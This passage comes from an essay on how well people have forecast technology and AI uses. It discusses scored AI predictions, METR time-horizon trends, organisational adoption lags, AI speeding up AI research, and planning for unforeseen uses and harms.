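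Science-fiction writers have a mixed record too. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, had the research firm Arb collect and score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He judged that Asimov and Clarke had similar hit rates, though Asimov's correct predictions were more impressive, and that Heinlein did worst. He thought the three were fallible but not guessing blindly.

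The programmer Dan Luu disagreed, according to *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022). Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and concluded that their record was bad overall, and that this counts against current attempts to plan for the distant future. He scored the physicist and popular writer Michio Kaku at 3 per cent, and found the trend-spotter John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. By Luu's account, the futurists with poor records relied heavily on a few fashionable ideas, such as biotechnology or anything "quantum", to solve every problem.

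Karnofsky and Luu looked at different people, so they could both be right. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear standard for a good score. A 45 per cent hit rate would be excellent for a list of surprising inventions with exact dates, but poor for a list of things already in the laboratory. A hit rate also ignores how the forecaster ranked the uses, so Edison's list for the phonograph would score very well.

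### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI are newer, and many include numbers and dates, which makes them easier to score. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored eighteen months of these forecasts, including his own and those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting political events.

| Kind of forecast | Question | What people expected | What happened |
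|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Capability | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
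| Use | Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Use | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect | Large changes in GDP or employment by now | Most: none | None |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

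The errors about capability were very large, in one case nearly three decades. The errors about use were much smaller, and most people were right about the wider economy. This is weak evidence against Wise's finding that effects are harder to predict than technology, because "no large effect on GDP within two years" is an easy forecast that would have been right for almost every technology in history. Todd's comparison is little help in judging how well people can foresee AI's effects over twenty years.

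Todd traces many of his errors to one cause. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he guessed that the new pace would partly fade. He also misread the shape of the curve. A score that doubles five times from 2 per cent reaches 64, but someone who expects it to gain two points each time would predict 12. One change in the trend explains so many of the misses that they are closer to a single surprise than to a dozen independent ones.

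Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that by December the best model would manage software tasks that take a skilled person about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. An exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress published in 2025, which overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around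 $65 billion.

These are mostly forecasts of scores, sums and dates, not of the new uses people will find. Someone who got every one of them right would still not have known that teenagers would use chatbots as friends.

### If AI is like electricity, or like the industrial revolution

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued that the right historical comparison depends on how much human labour AI can replace. If AI is another general-purpose technology, its effects should be large but gradual, as with steam and electricity, because people will have to invent complements and reorganise their work. If AI can replace human labour in nearly everything, the better comparison is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed the long-run rate of economic growth. No general-purpose technology has clearly done that alone.

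The seven cases can test only the first half of this, because none of the machines could take over labour in general. People designed every new factory, wrote every payroll program and decided which uses to pay for. A forecaster who relies on the forty-year lags of electricity and computers therefore assumes that people will keep doing those jobs. That assumption is reasonable for the next few years in most industries, but doubtful for the next forty.

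### Organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to decide how fast society changes. They were starting a research organisation to study the obstacles to that change. Two of them had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since even electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense.

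Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They think the useful question is how to run trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some people conclude from the length of trials that AI will change little.

Electric motors and office computers fit this view well, because firms gained most from them only after reorganising. The view fits less well where people could adopt the technology without asking an employer, as with home radios and chatbots. So organisations will probably set the pace in hospitals and banks, but much less so at home or in a field like mathematics, where one result can stand on its own.

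### Does the pace of improvement break the comparison?

Some people think AI is improving too fast for the old lags to be much of a guide. Their main evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model fails half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

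A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, a horizon of 27 hours would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months. By contrast, steam power took 150 years to become eight times cheaper.

The trend itself looks solid, but its meaning is less clear:

- *Robustness.* ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could be out by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
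- *Uneven steps.* Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
- *Real work.* Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.
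- *Judgement.* METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at marking philosophical arguments.

Even if the trend continues, fast improvement alone wouldn't invalidate the comparison with earlier technologies, since computers improved much faster than electricity did and American industry adopted them more slowly. The comparison would fail only if AI also got better at the work that caused the delays.

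### Could AI find its own uses?

The most important argument against relying on history is that AI might remove the lag that every earlier technology had. Unlike a dynamo, an AI system can propose uses for itself, write the software they need and perhaps plan how to reorganise work around them.

There is good evidence that this is happening in one industry, AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR saw no bottleneck that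 would stop the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as weaker evidence that runaway progress will follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra research labour from helping, though the shortage could still limit the gains later.

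An AI laboratory is unusually well suited to this because its product is software, its staff are experts in the new tool, and it can test many ideas by running them. Elsewhere, much of the delay had causes other than a lack of ideas. A clever machine that recommended electric layouts in 1891 would have added nothing, because engineers were already recommending them.

As a rough illustration of the limit, with invented figures, suppose a company needs ten years to rebuild itself around a new technology. Design and software take four years, construction takes three, and permits, training and winning over customers take three. If AI does the design and software ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 years, and it would take six even if that work were instant. A company whose whole product is software might spend nine of the ten years on work AI can speed up, and at the same tenfold speed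 it would finish in less than two.

The strongest reply is that AI doesn't need to convert old companies. New factories adopted electric layouts first, and Walmart's competitors had to reorganise because Walmart had done so. If AI makes it cheap to start a company with few employees and no old plant, newcomers could force old firms to change much sooner than they would have chosen to. This seems plausible to the extent that newcomers can get customers, licences and buildings as easily as they get software.

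Finding a use also involves more than suggesting it. In a reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr compared technology to evolution, where mutation supplies variety and selection determines what survives. He thought both were unpredictable, and noted that 70 per cent of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year. AI can greatly increase variety, but customers do the selecting and have no more hours than before, which may be why the recent flood of new apps has not increased their total use. Where a computer can do the selecting, as with mathematical proofs, the argument that AI will find its own uses is much more convincing.

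### Planning without knowing the uses

Rosenberg therefore thought governments should avoid committing early to one large project, and should instead fund many smaller ones and decide in steps. He criticized American energy policy after the war for concentrating on nuclear power and neglecting the alternatives. He also valued markets for letting people test different hunches and for ending failures quickly.

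In the early 1930s aircraft designers could not tell whether to enclose landing wheels in streamlined covers or fold them into the aircraft, according to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996). John Northrop chose covers because they left the wing intact and, in wind-tunnel tests, reduced drag almost as much as folding gear. Aircraft then got faster, folding gear became more reliable, and a rubber ring developed for car brakes stopped its hydraulics from leaking. The industry settled on folding gear after about a decade of trials, whereas a standard imposed in 1931 would probably have required covers.

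Some preparations are useful whatever the uses turn out to be. Edison's wires supplied motors as well as lamps. For AI, the nearest equivalents are probably faster ways to check results, since slow checking already limits programming, laboratory science and academic publishing. Planners can also rule things out, as Mokyr did when he said that a 300-pound insect would not survive. He said that such statements fall short of prediction but save effort. Planners can also decide what to do if a model reaches a measured level of ability, without guessing when it will.

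All of Rosenberg's reasons why new uses surprise people also apply to harmful uses. Researchers built ARPANET to share computers, but in 1978 a salesman used it to send an advertisement to several hundred people, probably the first spam email. Harmful uses may also arrive with a shorter lag than useful ones. A company has to retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and persuade customers before it can do something new, whereas Nevil Maskelyne needed only a transmitter to interrupt Marconi's demonstration. Slow adoption by organisations is therefore little reason to expect misuse to be slow too.

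This is a good reason to make resilience central to managing AI's risks, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. They call it the most neglected defence. Resilience is the ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever caused it. For example, a hospital with working backups can recover from a computer attack that nobody imagined. Resilience helps less when harm is fast, irreversible or very large, so it can't replace testing models before release.

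Medicine already plans for uses and harms that nobody predicted. Regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale, then collect reports for as long as doctors prescribe it, because some side effects appear only among millions of patients. AI companies could do something similar by releasing models to a few users first and watching what people do with them. They already sample conversations, which is a start.

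Monitoring how a technology is used helps only if someone can still act on the findings. In the 1920s, shoe shops began using X-rays to show customers how well their shoes fitted. American shops had about 10,000 of these machines by the early 1950s, and many were used on children. Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957, about thirty years after they appeared.
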